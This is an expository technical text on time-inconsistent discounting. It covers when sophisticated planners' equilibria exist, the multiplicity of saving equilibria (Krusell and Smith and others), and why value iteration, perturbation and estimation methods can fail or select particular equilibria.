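Skalse and Abate construct a problem called Tempt to show that a sophisticated planner may have to randomise if the problem has no fixed maximum length. At a crossroads, the planner can go up for an immediate reward of 1, or go down and receive a reward of 100 after 29 further steps. If she goes up, she returns to the crossroads two steps later with probability 0.99, and otherwise the problem ends. Her discount function is 1/(1 + t).

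Going down is worth 100/30, or 3.333. If she goes up now and on every later visit, going up is worth

1 + 0.99/3 + 0.99²/5 + … = 3.008,

so "always up" isn't an equilibrium. If she goes up now and down on the next visit, going up is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100/32 = 4.094. (Skalse and Abate give 4.125, which leaves out the 1% chance that the problem ends first, but the comparison comes out the same.) "Always down" isn't an equilibrium either. No stationary deterministic policy is therefore sophisticated.

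Skalse and Abate claim more than this, because their proposition covers every deterministic policy, including those that depend on what has happened so far. In their proof, they take a policy that goes down at some point and compare 3.333 with the value of going up once and then down. But a policy that goes down on one visit doesn't have to go down on the next. If she goes up now and will next go down k visits later, going up is worth the sum of the first k terms of the series above plus 0.99^k × 100/(2k + 30).

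| Visits until she next goes down | Value of going up now |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.094 |
| 3 | 4.221 |
| 10 | 3.904 |
| 20 | 3.564 |
| 33 | 3.338 |
| 34 | 3.326 |
| never | 3.008 |

The value rises until k = 3 and then falls. It is above 3.333 for every k up to 33 and below 3.333 for every larger k. A policy that goes down on every 34th visit is therefore sophisticated. On a visit when it goes down, the next visit when it does so is 34 away, so going up would be worth only 3.326. On every other visit, the next visit when it goes down is at most 33 away, so going up is worth at least 3.338. There are 34 such equilibria, one for each visit on which the planner might first go down.

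So the proposition is true for stationary policies but false for deterministic policies in general. The existence theorem in *Time Consistent Discounting* leads to the same conclusion. It guarantees a deterministic equilibrium for a class of problems that includes Tempt, once the rewards are divided by 100 to bring them between 0 and 1. That equilibrium may depend on the history, so it doesn't conflict with what Skalse and Abate's proof establishes.

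Tempt also has a stationary mixed equilibrium, in which the planner goes down with a probability of about 0.013 on each visit. Because the problem may end before she goes down, she has only about a 57% chance of ever taking the path to the reward of 100. In the cyclical equilibria, the chance is between 72% and 100%, depending on the visit on which she first goes down.

Skalse and Abate's canonical rule, under which a stationary policy mixes evenly over tied actions, doesn't select a single equilibrium in any of these examples. The unpleasant task has no canonical equilibrium, because its stationary equilibrium needs a probability of 0.4, and Tempt has none for a similar reason. The exercise habit has two, "always continue" and "always quit", because neither involves a tie. A model that applies noise to the canonical policy's values therefore has no values to use in two of the examples and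 two possible sets of values in the third.

### When an equilibrium exists

All three examples have at least one equilibrium, but backward induction can't guarantee that one exists when there is no last period. The available existence proofs differ in their assumptions about the problem and in the kind of equilibrium they establish.

*Time Consistent Discounting* proves that an equilibrium exists by solving shortened versions of the problem. The proof sets all rewards after date T to zero, solves the resulting problem by backward induction, and repeats this for later and later T. Some sequence of these policies always converges, meaning that its members agree on longer and longer stretches of the problem, and its limit is an equilibrium of the original problem. The proof requires a finite number of actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and a total expected discounted value of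 rewards after T that shrinks to zero as T grows. The last condition always holds if the discount weights have a finite sum, as β-δ weights do when δ is below 1. It can fail for the weights 1/(1 + t), whose sum is infinite.

The method finds only equilibria that are limits of solutions with a last period. In the exercise habit example, it finds the quitting equilibrium but can never find "always continue". In the unpleasant task example, with δ reduced slightly below 1 so that the condition holds, it can find any of the three cycles, depending on the sequence of deadlines.

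Skalse and Abate's theorem for problems of unbounded length provides a stationary policy instead. It requires finitely many states and actions, and every policy must reach the end of the problem with probability 1. The second condition lets the theorem cover any discount function because it bounds the value of every policy. If the problem has at least probability q of ending within every n steps, and no reward exceeds m in size, the value of any policy is at most mn/q, whatever the discount weights. Tempt meets the condition because it has a 1% chance of ending after each step up. The unpleasant task and the exercise habit don't, since the person can wait or continue forever.

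The proof uses a fixed-point argument, which the unpleasant task illustrates. Let p be the probability with which later selves act. Today's self acts for certain if p is below 0.4 and waits for certain if it is above. If she could not randomise, her best response would never match the behaviour she expects, because it jumps from acting to waiting at 0.4. When p is exactly 0.4 she is indifferent, so if she can randomise, acting with probability 0.4 is a best response that matches what she expects. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to any finite number of states and actions.

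The theorem guarantees at least one match between expectation and response but doesn't limit how many there are. In the exercise habit example, the best response is to quit if later selves are expected to continue with a probability below 13/18, and to continue if the probability is higher. Expectation and response match at probabilities of 0, 13/18 and 1.

Abbring and colleagues report that Peeters (2004), in *Hyperbolic discounting in stochastic games*, studied the case of finitely many states and found that the existence of an equilibrium requires mixed strategies. They correct an earlier paper that relied on Peeters for a model with random shocks to utility. His result doesn't cover such a model, which has infinitely many possible states. Their own proof gives a stationary equilibrium without deliberate randomisation, because the shocks smooth the choice probabilities. They note that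 the proof doesn't rule out multiple equilibria.

| Result | Main conditions | Equilibrium it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate, bounded length | finitely many states and actions, a fixed maximum length | stationary and deterministic |
| Skalse and Abate, unbounded length | finitely many states and actions, every policy eventually reaches the end | stationary, may randomise |
| *Time Consistent Discounting* | finitely many actions and observations, bounded rewards, a vanishing distant future | deterministic, may depend on history |
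| Peeters | finitely many states | may randomise |
| Abbring and colleagues | β-δ discounting with δ below 1, finitely many observed states, random shocks | stationary, deterministic given the shocks |

The choice of theorem matters to a researcher who wants to consider only stationary deterministic policies, perhaps because they are easy to store and search. Neither of the first two proofs for endless or unbounded problems guarantees an equilibrium among these policies, and the unpleasant task and Tempt have none. On those two problems, a program that searches only these policies will either fail to converge or return a policy that isn't an equilibrium.

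Problems with a continuous state, such as wealth, need further conditions. If the next state has a probability density, many β-δ problems of this kind have a stationary equilibrium in which the planner randomises between at most two actions in any state. *Markov perfect equilibria in a dynamic decision model with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2020) constructs equilibria for problems with uncountably many states by a generalised form of policy iteration, which repeatedly revises a policy using the values that policy produces. Its model also allows preferences and opportunities to change over time.

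## Saving decisions with a continuum of equilibria

When the state is a person's wealth, which can take any value, a sophisticated planner can have infinitely many stationary equilibria. Krusell and Smith (2003), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, found them in a very simple saving problem, where one person with β-δ preferences divides her resources between consumption and saving, with no uncertainty and no last period. The same person can end up with very different wealth depending on the equilibrium.

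### The saver's problem

Let k be the person's wealth at the start of a period. She has resources f(k), which she divides between consumption and next period's wealth, k′. If she earns a constant interest rate, f(k) = Rk + w, where R is the gross return (1.05 at 5% interest) and w is her labour income. Each extra unit of consumption adds less to her utility u than the one before.

A stationary rule g gives the wealth she passes on as a function of the wealth she has. The current self expects her successors to follow g and chooses k′ to maximise

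u(f(k) − k′) + βδV(k′).

The long-run value V satisfies a second equation,

V(k) = u(f(k) − g(k)) + δV(g(k)).

The rule is an equilibrium if g(k) is a best choice for the current self at every k.

One equilibrium is easy to find when utility is logarithmic and there is no labour income. In this equilibrium, the person always saves the fraction βδ/(1 − δ + βδ) of her resources. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, this is 93.0%, compared with 95% for a planner without present bias. The model is harder to use than an ordinary saving model only because it has other equilibria too.

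### A rule with steps

Krusell and Smith construct other equilibria by choosing a resting point k̄, the wealth at which the person will eventually settle. They then choose an infinite sequence of wealth levels s₀, s₁, s₂, … below k̄ that rises towards it. If her wealth is at least sₙ but below sₙ₊₁, she saves sₙ₊₁, so she climbs one step each period. If her wealth is anywhere from k̄ up to some higher limit, she saves k̄ and spends any excess at once.

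For example, let R = 1.2, β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 and k̄ = 100. If the first step is at 99, the next ones are at roughly 99.29, 99.50 and 99.64. Someone with wealth of either 99.1 or 99.2 saves 99.29.

The positions of the steps come from an indifference condition. At exactly sₙ, the person must be indifferent between staying there and climbing to the next step:

u(f(sₙ) − sₙ) + βδV(sₙ) = u(f(sₙ) − sₙ₊₁) + βδV(sₙ₊₁).

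Her savings grow under this rule. To see why she follows it, suppose she has 99 and considers saving slightly more than the 99.29 it prescribes. Her successor would still save 99.50 and would consume the extra saving and its return. Each extra cent saved would give the successor 1.2 cents to consume, which the current self values at only 0.7 × 0.95 × 1.2 ≈ 0.8 cents, so she is better off not saving more.

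If the current self saves slightly less than 99.29, her successor falls just below a step and saves 99.29 instead of 99.50. At the step, the successor is indifferent between the two, but the current self strictly prefers 99.50 because she is more patient about her successor's choice than her successor is. Near the resting point, her loss is about δ(1 − β) times the size of her successor's step, or 0.285 × 0.21 ≈ 0.06 units of consumption. She would incur this loss for an arbitrarily small gain in consumption today. Larger deviations, such as skipping a step, fail because of the curvature of her utility function.

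Without present bias, the loss from saving slightly less would be zero. The steps hold only because successive selves disagree.

### Which wealth levels can be resting points

A short calculation shows when such steps exist. Close to the resting point, consumption hardly changes from one period to the next, so one can measure everything in units of consumption. Suppose one step has size d and the next has size λd. Climbing the first costs d today, so indifference requires it to raise V by d/(βδ). It raises the successor's resources by Rd but also makes her save λd more, and the period after that begins one step higher, which is worth λd/(βδ). Therefore

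d/(βδ) = Rd − λd + δ × λd/(βδ),

which gives λ = (1 − βδR)/[δ(1 − β)]. The steps approach the resting point only if λ is between 0 and 1. This is true when

1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) < R < 1/(βδ).

In the example, λ is 0.71, so each step is about 29% smaller than the last.

Krusell and Smith prove that any k̄ whose gross return f′(k̄) lies in this interval can be a resting point. For every starting wealth in some neighbourhood just below k̄, there is an equilibrium with its first step at that wealth, and different first steps give different rules. So there is a continuum of resting points, and a continuum of paths leads to each one.

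| β, with δ = 0.95 | Lower end of the interval | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.105 | 2.105 |
| 0.7 | 1.075 | 1.504 |
| 0.9 | 1.058 | 1.170 |
| 0.99 | 1.053 | 1.063 |
| 1 | 1.053 | 1.053 |

The interval has width (1 − β)/β, so it shrinks to the single point 1/δ as β approaches 1. The sophisticated saver has many resting points for a range of interest rates, while an ordinary saver with a constant interest rate has them only if R is exactly 1/δ.

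With β = 0.7 and a period of one year, the range starts at an interest rate of 7.5%, which is more than most savings accounts pay. But the starting point depends heavily on δ, and with δ = 0.99 it is 1.4%.

### Optimism about one's own saving

Krusell and Smith's 2000 version of the paper explains the multiple equilibria by the person's expectations about herself. As with the exercise habit, saving today is more attractive if she expects her next self to keep most of any extra wealth rather than spend it. Two otherwise identical people could therefore behave differently because one is optimistic about her future conduct and the other is pessimistic.

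Multiple equilibria also arise when wealth is discrete. Krusell and Smith restricted wealth to 150 levels and found 30 equilibria by computer, and finer grids didn't reduce the multiplicity. When the model has a last period and the grid is fine, the first-period saving rule cycles as the horizon grows instead of converging. Krusell and Smith suspect this is also why standard numerical methods cycle on the problem.

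Krusell and Smith show that at any resting point inside the permitted range, the person would be better off in some equilibrium that leads to higher wealth. But generally no single ranking of their equilibria holds at every wealth level. If she chooses the equilibrium she likes best now, it may lead her to a level of wealth at which she prefers another. If she can choose again there, her original expectations were wrong, as in the stopping problem where every self hoped that her successor would stop.

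Krusell and Smith leave open whether to read this result as a theory of optimism and pessimism or as a reason to doubt a model that makes such weak predictions in its most basic application.

### Consumption that falls as wealth rises

Even when there is only one equilibrium, a sophisticated saver's consumption can fall, sometimes in a sudden jump, as she becomes richer. In *Dynamic Choices of Hyperbolic Consumers*, Harris and Laibson (2001) studied a saver with random income who cannot borrow, using mathematical methods that allow for such jumps.

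A saving problem with only three periods can have a continuum of equilibria. Suppose utility is logarithmic, β = 0.5, δ = 1 and savings earn no interest. The person receives an income of 1 in each of the last two periods and can't borrow. The last self spends everything she has. The second self saves nothing unless she inherits more than 1 in savings.

| Wealth in the first period | First self consumes | First self saves | Second self saves |
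|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4.4 | 3.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 0.17 |

When the first self's wealth passes about 4.42, her consumption drops from 3.61 to 3.21. Below that wealth, she saves only for the second self, who will spend it all. Above it, she saves enough that the second self will leave some for the third, and she cares equally about both. The value of an additional unit of savings rises by a third when this sharing begins, so the first self never chooses savings close to that level. Her savings instead jump from below it to above it.

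Harris and Laibson express this effect as a modified Euler equation, the condition that balances consumption today against consumption tomorrow. Where consumption changes smoothly with wealth, it is

u′(cₜ) = R E[(βδm + δ(1 − m)) u′(cₜ₊₁)],

where m is the next self's marginal propensity to consume, or the fraction of an extra unit of wealth that she would spend. The person acts as if her discount factor were an average of βδ and δ, with more weight on βδ the more her next self would spend. In the example, this discount factor is 0.5 when the second self spends everything. It rises to 0.67 when she passes on a third of any extra wealth.

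Income risk smooths out the jump. Suppose the second period's income is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 − h and 1 + h, and the second self learns it before deciding. The first self then doesn't know exactly how much it must save for the second self to share, so the value of saving changes gradually. With h = 0.25, the jump disappears, but consumption still falls over a range of wealth. With h = 0.5, consumption always rises with wealth.

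When present bias is milder, less risk is needed to ensure that consumption rises with wealth. In this example, consumption always rises with wealth if h is at least (1/β − 1)/2, which is 0.21 for β = 0.7 and 0.06 for β = 0.9. Harris and Laibson find something similar in their more general model, where consumption is a continuous and increasing function of wealth if income is random and β is close enough to 1.

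In their later paper, Harris and Laibson report that the irregularities occur only in a limited range of parameters, notably when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is well below one. Logarithmic utility has a coefficient of one, but the three-period example has no income risk unless one adds it. They also cite O'Donoghue and Rabin, who observe that naive planners don't have these problems, and add that even partial awareness of future inconsistency is enough to cause them.

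The length of a period also affects these jumps. Laibson and Maxted (2022), in *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, solved a consumption model by backward induction and found downward jumps when each period lasted a year. With sufficiently short periods, the solutions were numerically indistinguishable from one another. A researcher who finds a jump in an annual model should therefore check whether it remains in a monthly one before explaining it psychologically.

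### Rules that depend on past conduct

All these equilibria are stationary, so the person's choices depend only on her current wealth. Her choices could instead depend on what she did before, as when she follows a rule but stops trusting herself once she has broken it. Laibson, in 1994, and Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, in work that began in 1999, showed that such history-dependent strategies also produce many equilibria.

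The planner again has logarithmic utility, no labour income, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, and now earns 6% interest. Under the simple stationary rule, she saves 93.0% of her resources each period and her wealth shrinks by 1.4%. Every self would prefer that she and all her successors save 94.9%, which would make wealth grow by 0.6% each period. The planner can sustain this by saving 94.9% as long as every earlier self has done so, and 93.0% forever after any lapse.

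No self then gains by breaking the rule. If she breaks it, her best choice is to save 93.0%, and all her successors will do the same. Keeping the rule is as valuable to her as having 6% more wealth once the rule has lapsed. The same threat can support any constant saving rate from 93.0% to about 96.4%. The same preferences can therefore lead wealth to shrink by 1.4% each period, grow by 2.2%, or change at any rate in between.

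One objection to the threat is that after a lapse, all the selves would be better off forgiving it. If the planner expects to be forgiven, the threat no longer deters her. Krusell and Smith exclude history-dependent strategies, partly because they hope to get sharper predictions and partly because they think bygones should be bygones.

In *Poverty and Self-Control* (2015), Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin use such strategies to explain why poverty may persist. In their model, people with few assets may be unable to sustain saving, while richer people with the same preferences can accumulate wealth without limit. A person near her borrowing limit has little to lose from a lapse, so she has less reason to avoid one. An observer who ignored this could wrongly conclude that richer people save more because they are more patient.

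### What remains determinate

Cao and Werning (2018), in *Saving and Dissaving with Hyperbolic Discounting*, give conditions under which a person either saves at every wealth level in all stationary equilibria or runs down her wealth at every level in all of them. Which she does depends on whether the interest rate is above or below a threshold set by her impatience alone. They don't claim that the equilibrium is unique, and they find several in some cases.

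Because the threshold depends only on impatience, one solved example is enough to locate it. With logarithmic utility and no labour income, wealth is multiplied each period by Rβδ/(1 − δ + βδ). This factor is above 1 exactly when

R > 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ).

The threshold is therefore the lower end of Krusell and Smith's interval. At every return in that interval, the person saves at all wealth levels according to Cao and Werning's result, but spends anything above k̄ under Krusell and Smith's rule.

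The two results are compatible because Krusell and Smith's theorem restricts how much wealth the person can have. In the example with R = 1.2 and k̄ = 100, if utility is logarithmic and there is no labour income, the theorem covers wealth only up to about 104.2. If she could save more, and expected all her successors to follow the simple rule of saving 93.0% starting from wealth of 111.6, she would leave the resting point at once, because by saving 111.6 she would lose 0.87 units of utility today and gain 17.7.

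Staying at 100 therefore requires her to be pessimistic about what she would do at higher levels of wealth too. Krusell and Smith's 2000 version suggests using a computer to extend the steps to a wider range, but notes that one would have to check whether the person is still choosing optimally. Under Cao and Werning's conditions, no such extension to all wealth levels can succeed. This removes the most troubling part of the indeterminacy for someone who earns a constant interest rate and can accumulate freely. It doesn't settle the case of a farmer or business owner whose return falls as she invests more.

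How fast she saves or dissaves may still differ between equilibria, and her saving rule may still jump. Eyigungor and Chatterjee, in *Continuous Markov equilibria with quasi-geometric discounting* (2016), prove that the standard model has no continuous stationary equilibrium if wealth has a strictly positive lower bound. The reason is much the same as in the three-period example. Near the bound, the next self would save only the minimum, and the value of extra savings rises at the point where she would begin to save more.

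Eyigungor and Chatterjee restore continuity by letting the person choose a lottery over next period's wealth. In the three-period example, the first self would like a fair gamble between savings of about 0.70 and 1.39, which lie on either side of the point she avoids. If such gambles are available, her consumption stays at 3.39 as her wealth rises from 4.09 to 4.78, instead of jumping down. However, a researcher who adopts this approach must assume that people have access to these lotteries and would use them.

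Cao and Werning (2016), in *Dynamic Savings Choices with Disagreements*, study a continuous-time model in which decision makers take turns in power and value spending more while they hold it. Hyperbolic discounting is the special case in which the ratio between the marginal utilities of those in and out of power is constant. If that ratio may vary with spending, Cao and Werning can work backwards from any smooth consumption function to preferences that support it. A smooth consumption function alone therefore cannot be used to test the model if the form of the preferences is left open.

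If he assumes β-δ preferences, the direction of saving does tell him something. Under Cao and Werning's conditions, someone who accumulates wealth at interest rate r in a stationary equilibrium must have

β > (1 − δ)/(δr).

At an interest rate of 5%, this means β is above 0.41 if δ is 0.98, and above 0.83 if δ is 0.96. The observation therefore limits the possible combinations of β and δ but does not identify either one.

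The bound also assumes that she ignores her past conduct. The person who kept to a saving rate of 94.9% had β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, and she accumulated wealth at an interest rate of 6%. An observer who knew her δ but assumed a stationary equilibrium would conclude that her β was above 0.88.

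## Computing an equilibrium and detecting failure

Most of the examples so far can be solved by hand, but estimating someone's utilities from data usually requires a computer. The standard method for problems with no last period is value iteration. It always works for an ordinary planner with finitely many states and actions, but for a sophisticated planner it may cycle forever or reach different equilibria from different starting points.

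### Why value iteration can fail

For an ordinary planner, the program starts with any guess at the value of each state. On each pass, it finds the best action in every state, using the guess as the value of what follows. The value of that action becomes the new guess. If two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state, they differ by at most 10δ after one pass, because the next period counts only δ as much as the present and picking the best action can't widen the gap. With δ = 0.95, they differ by less than 0.06 after 100 passes. A map that shrinks every distance by at least a constant factor is called a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, a guess that another pass leaves unchanged, and the iteration approaches it from any start.

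Each self of a β-δ planner chooses an action using the factor βδ, but the program passes back a value computed with δ. If a small change in the guess switches the action, the value passed back jumps. Two nearly identical guesses can therefore be far apart after one pass, so the map is not a contraction.

In the unpleasant task example, the program cycles and never converges. Let C be the long-run cost of starting a day with the task undone. Today's self waits if (10 + C)/2 is below 25, which means C is below 40. If she waits, the new value of C is 10 higher, and if she acts, it is 25. Starting from 25, the program computes 35, 45, 25, 35, 45 and so on forever. Each pass adds a day to the horizon, which is equivalent to moving the deadline one day later.

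With the exercise habit, the iteration does converge, but the starting guess determines whether it converges to "always continue" or "always quit". The threshold is 20/9, the same as for the terminal value.

A common remedy is damping, in which the program moves only a small part of the way to each new value. In the unpleasant task, if the program moves 1% of the way on each pass, C rises by 0.1 when it is below 40 and falls by about 0.15 when it is above. C therefore settles close to 40, its value in the stationary mixed equilibrium. The computed action keeps switching, but the self acts on about 40% of the passes, which matches her equilibrium probability of acting. Damping doesn't find the mixed equilibrium of the exercise habit, because the value there moves away from 20/9 on both sides.

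The same circularity arises in continuous time. In *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016) derive an equation for the equilibrium value that contains other unknown functions. Those functions depend on the equilibrium rule, which comes from the first equation, so one has to solve for everything together. Björk and his coauthors prove that a solution of the system gives an equilibrium, but note that there may be several.

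### A cycle around a single equilibrium

Random errors in choice make choice probabilities change smoothly, but this doesn't always cure the problem. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, give a counterexample with only two states. A person in a bad situation gets a payoff of −2 per period. She can make an effort a between 0 and 1, which lowers her payoff by a further 4a and gives her a probability a of escaping for good. Her discount weights are 1, 0.5, 0.49, 0.485 and so on, very close to β-δ weights with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99. She chooses her effort with a little noise, at an inverse temperature of 100.

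Cao and Wang apply policy iteration, which computes a noisy best response to the current values and then the values that would result if every self behaved that way. The model has only one stationary equilibrium, with an average effort of about 0.49, but the iteration doesn't find it. If later selves will escape at once, the future costs the current self about 3. Escaping now costs 4, so she puts it off. If every self puts it off, the future costs about 51, so the next response is to escape at once. The iteration alternates between these two responses indefinitely.

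Their formulas imply that, near the equilibrium, each pass multiplies an error in the continuation value by about −33. With damping of 1%, the multiplier becomes about 0.66, and the iteration converges from nearby.

Cao and Wang also prove that undamped policy iteration converges to a unique equilibrium if the person discounts the future heavily enough. The less noise there is in her choices, the more heavily she must discount for the result to apply, so it is less useful to a researcher who wants a nearly error-free planner.

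### Smooth solutions of the saving problem

Krusell and Smith reported in 2000 that value iteration fails on a growth model whose solution they already knew. In the model, a person with logarithmic utility produces output k^α from capital k, and the capital wears out completely each period. In the smooth equilibrium, she saves the fraction βδα/(1 − δα + βδα) of her output. Krusell and Smith blamed the failure on the model's many step-function equilibria.

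Maliar and Maliar (2006), in *Indeterminacy in a log–linearized neoclassical growth model with quasi-geometric discounting*, carry out the iteration by hand from a value of zero and do reach the smooth solution. If the current guess is A + B ln k, the self saves the fraction βδB/(1 + βδB), and the new guess has the same form with B replaced by α(1 + δB). With α = 0.36 and δ = 0.95, B takes the values 0, 0.36, 0.483, 0.525 and so on towards 0.547, and each pass removes about two thirds of the remaining error. Every guess in this sequence is smooth, but a computer that stores values on a grid introduces small irregularities, and the selves respond to them. Krusell and Smith noticed that value iteration may converge if the approximation is crude enough to rule out such irregularities.

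Maliar and Maliar (2005), in *Solving the Neoclassical Growth Model with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, instead look directly for a saving rule that satisfies Harris and Laibson's modified Euler equation. Their program starts with a guessed rule at grid points and uses cubic interpolation between them. At each point, it uses the guessed rule and its slope to compute the consumption that the Euler equation requires, which gives a new rule. It then moves the guess about 1% of the way to the new rule and repeats.

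For the model with a known solution, whether the method converges depends on the grid and on β. (Values above 1 mean that the person is unusually patient in the short run.)

| Grid points | Values of β for which the method converges |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| 10,000 | fails even between 0.99 and 1.01 |

With 100 grid points and β = 0.8, the computed long-run capital stock is within 0.02% of the exact one. A finer grid prevents convergence here, although it normally improves accuracy. Maliar and Maliar explain that cubic interpolation on a coarse grid keeps the rule smooth, while a fine grid lets the program approach the step functions. These functions satisfy a version of the Euler equation that has differences in place of slopes.

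With 300 grid points, the solver fails for all values of β below 0.8, so an estimation search that discards failures can't return an estimate of 0.7, even if that is the true value.

Maliar and Maliar describe their solution as interior, meaning that it satisfies the Euler equation. This assumes that the saving rule has a slope everywhere, which excludes the step functions. The assumption is a selection rule, since nothing in the person's preferences makes her selves play the smooth equilibrium. A smooth equilibrium may not exist, as Eyigungor and Chatterjee proved for savers whose wealth has a positive lower bound. The Euler equation is also only a first-order condition. The self's objective may have several peaks, so a choice that satisfies the equation can be a local peak, or even a low point, rather than her best choice.

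Another approach, perturbation, approximates the saving rule by its level, slope and higher derivatives at the steady state, the capital stock k̄ that the rule leaves unchanged. In the growth model, the steady state must satisfy

1 = δ[βf′(k̄) + (1 − β)g′(k̄)],

where f is output and g is the saving rule. For an ordinary planner, β = 1, the slope g′ drops out, and the equation determines k̄. For a sophisticated planner, one equation has to determine both k̄ and g′. Differentiating again adds an equation but also another unknown derivative, so the researcher has to close the system with an assumption about the highest derivative.

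Linearising the model, as economists often do, produces a range of false solutions. With β = 0.8, δ = 0.96 and α = 0.33, every capital stock from about 0.129 to 0.177 appears to be a steady state, although the smooth equilibrium has only one, at 0.142. Maliar and Maliar conclude that log-linearisation is not an appropriate method for this model.

Higher-order perturbation hasn't settled whether the solution is unique. According to Maliar and Maliar, Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2002) used it to find a single interior solution, while Judd's (2004) version produced several for the same model. Judd argued that there can be more than one solution even when the highest derivative is held fixed. The grid method's results match those of Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith to the two decimal places they report, but this doesn't prove uniqueness, since both methods favour smooth rules.

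### How hard the problem can be

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Many equilibrium problems belong to a class called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but nobody knows a tractable method of finding one. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in the class.

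Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard in games where two players take turns. This holds even if the players discount each period by half and the equilibrium only has to be approximate, provided the approximation holds from every state. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the hardness result to some games in which one player controls all movement between states, even for a weaker kind of equilibrium that lets the players coordinate.

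The theorem doesn't apply directly to a planner's successive selves, even though they also act in turn. The two players can have unrelated rewards, whereas the selves share the same rewards and disagree only about their weights. To transfer the result, someone would have to show that every hard game can be rewritten as a decision problem with one reward function, one β and one δ. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang don't show this, so their theorem leaves open how hard it is to find a stationary β-δ equilibrium.

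One hardness result covers the selves of a single agent, but it concerns a different kind of inconsistency. In Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, each self discounts exponentially, but the discount factor changes from one self to the next. No algorithm can determine in polynomial time, for every case, whether the first self takes a given action in some equilibrium. This holds even if all selves up to date T share one discount factor and all later selves care only about the present.

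The hardness is less serious than it sounds, because it arises from how compactly a computer stores T. Storing a T of one million takes only 20 binary digits, but backward induction has to go through a million dates. If the input size grows in proportion to T, the hardness disappears. Gan and colleagues derive their result from the same difficulty for an ordinary planner with a distant last period, so the hardness doesn't come from disagreement among the selves.

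If the problem is small, a researcher can check every stationary deterministic rule. With two actions per state, there are 1,024 rules for 10 states but more than a billion for 30. This search also misses equilibria in which the person randomises.

Predicting a person's path through one of Kleinberg and his co-authors' task networks is easy, but designing the network can be harder. A teacher who may remove any of 30 optional steps has more than a billion possible networks to choose from. She can test each one quickly, but that doesn't give her a fast way to find the best. Inferring utilities is more like design than prediction, because the researcher has to search for rewards that would produce the behaviour he observed.

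### Learning an equilibrium from experience

Value iteration requires the probability of every transition between states, whereas model-free algorithms learn from observed transitions and rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues (2024) propose what they describe as the first model-free algorithm for finding a β-δ planner's stationary equilibrium. The algorithm slowly updates a table of estimated action values, and more quickly shifts its action probabilities towards the actions with higher estimated values. Updating the table slowly has much the same effect as damping.

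They prove that if both the values and the probabilities converge, the limit is an equilibrium. They don't prove that the algorithm converges.

In the experiment, a manager with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.9 can keep up to two cars in stock and faces random daily demand. Repeated runs produced three equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Chance of ordering only one car when the store is empty | Chance of ordering a car when one is in stock | Value from an empty store |
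|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 47% | 1,053 |
| 2 | 80% | 100% | 1,040.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 1,064 |

With one car in stock, the manager always orders another in the second equilibrium and never does in the third. The two values differ by only about 2%, so a researcher who compared only the values could easily miss this difference in behaviour.

Eshwar and colleagues also tried a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy to increase the planner's value directly. It found a rule worth 1,228 from an empty store, more than any of the equilibria, but the current self could get 1,235.5 by ordering one car instead of two. If every self did the same, the value would fall to 830.5. The algorithm looked for a rule the manager would like to commit to, but a sophisticated manager without a commitment device wouldn't follow it. Replacing exponential with β-δ weights in existing software can therefore produce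 a model of a planner who can commit, instead of a sophisticated planner who can't.

*Teaching Precommitted Agents* (2025) deals with planners who can commit. Their best policy uses one rule for the first step and another for all later steps. After the first step, a committed β-δ planner behaves like an exponential planner, so most of the problem is ordinary exponential planning. This result doesn't help compute the sophisticated planner's equilibrium.

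### Solving the game inside an estimation

In the nested approach to estimation, the researcher solves the game again for every candidate set of utilities. With 100,000 candidates and one second per game, this takes about 28 hours. Solving each game from ten starting points to look for other equilibria increases the time to nearly 12 days.

He can save time by starting each solution from the previous candidate's values, but the result may then depend on the order of the search. In the exercise habit example, if he starts from a benefit of 2.5 and works downwards, value iteration keeps finding "always continue" until the benefit falls below about 1.22. If he starts from 1 and works upwards, it keeps finding "always quit" until the benefit passes about 2.22. At a benefit of 1.5, the two searches give opposite predictions.

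Su and Judd, in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models* (2012), propose an alternative in which the researcher treats the utilities and the equilibrium values as unknowns in a single problem and maximises the likelihood subject to the equilibrium conditions. The solver needs to satisfy those conditions only at the end, so it avoids computing an exact equilibrium for every poor candidate.

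The two approaches can lead to different conclusions when there are several equilibria. Suppose someone exercises in every period, and the researcher knows everything except the benefit. If he solves each game by value iteration from zero, the program predicts quitting at every benefit up to 2.22, so he concludes that the true benefit is higher. If he uses the constrained approach, he can fit the same behaviour with any benefit above about 1.22, because "always continue" is an equilibrium at those benefits. He is then implicitly assuming that the person plays whichever equilibrium makes the data most probable.

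In a model with 1,000 states, the constrained approach adds at least 1,000 unknowns and as many conditions. Most solvers for such problems require conditions that change smoothly, but a sophisticated planner's best response may jump. The solver can also stop at a local maximum, so the researcher still has to try several starting points.

### Checking a computed equilibrium

A researcher can find many of these failures with a few extra runs. He should solve the game from several starting points, including zero, the values of an ordinary planner with the same δ, and random values. In the exercise habit example, starting from zero leads to quitting and starting from the ordinary planner's value of 5 leads to continuing, so two runs reveal both deterministic equilibria. He should also repeat the runs with damping, which can make a cycling run converge. Trying more starting points cannot prove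 that he has found every equilibrium.

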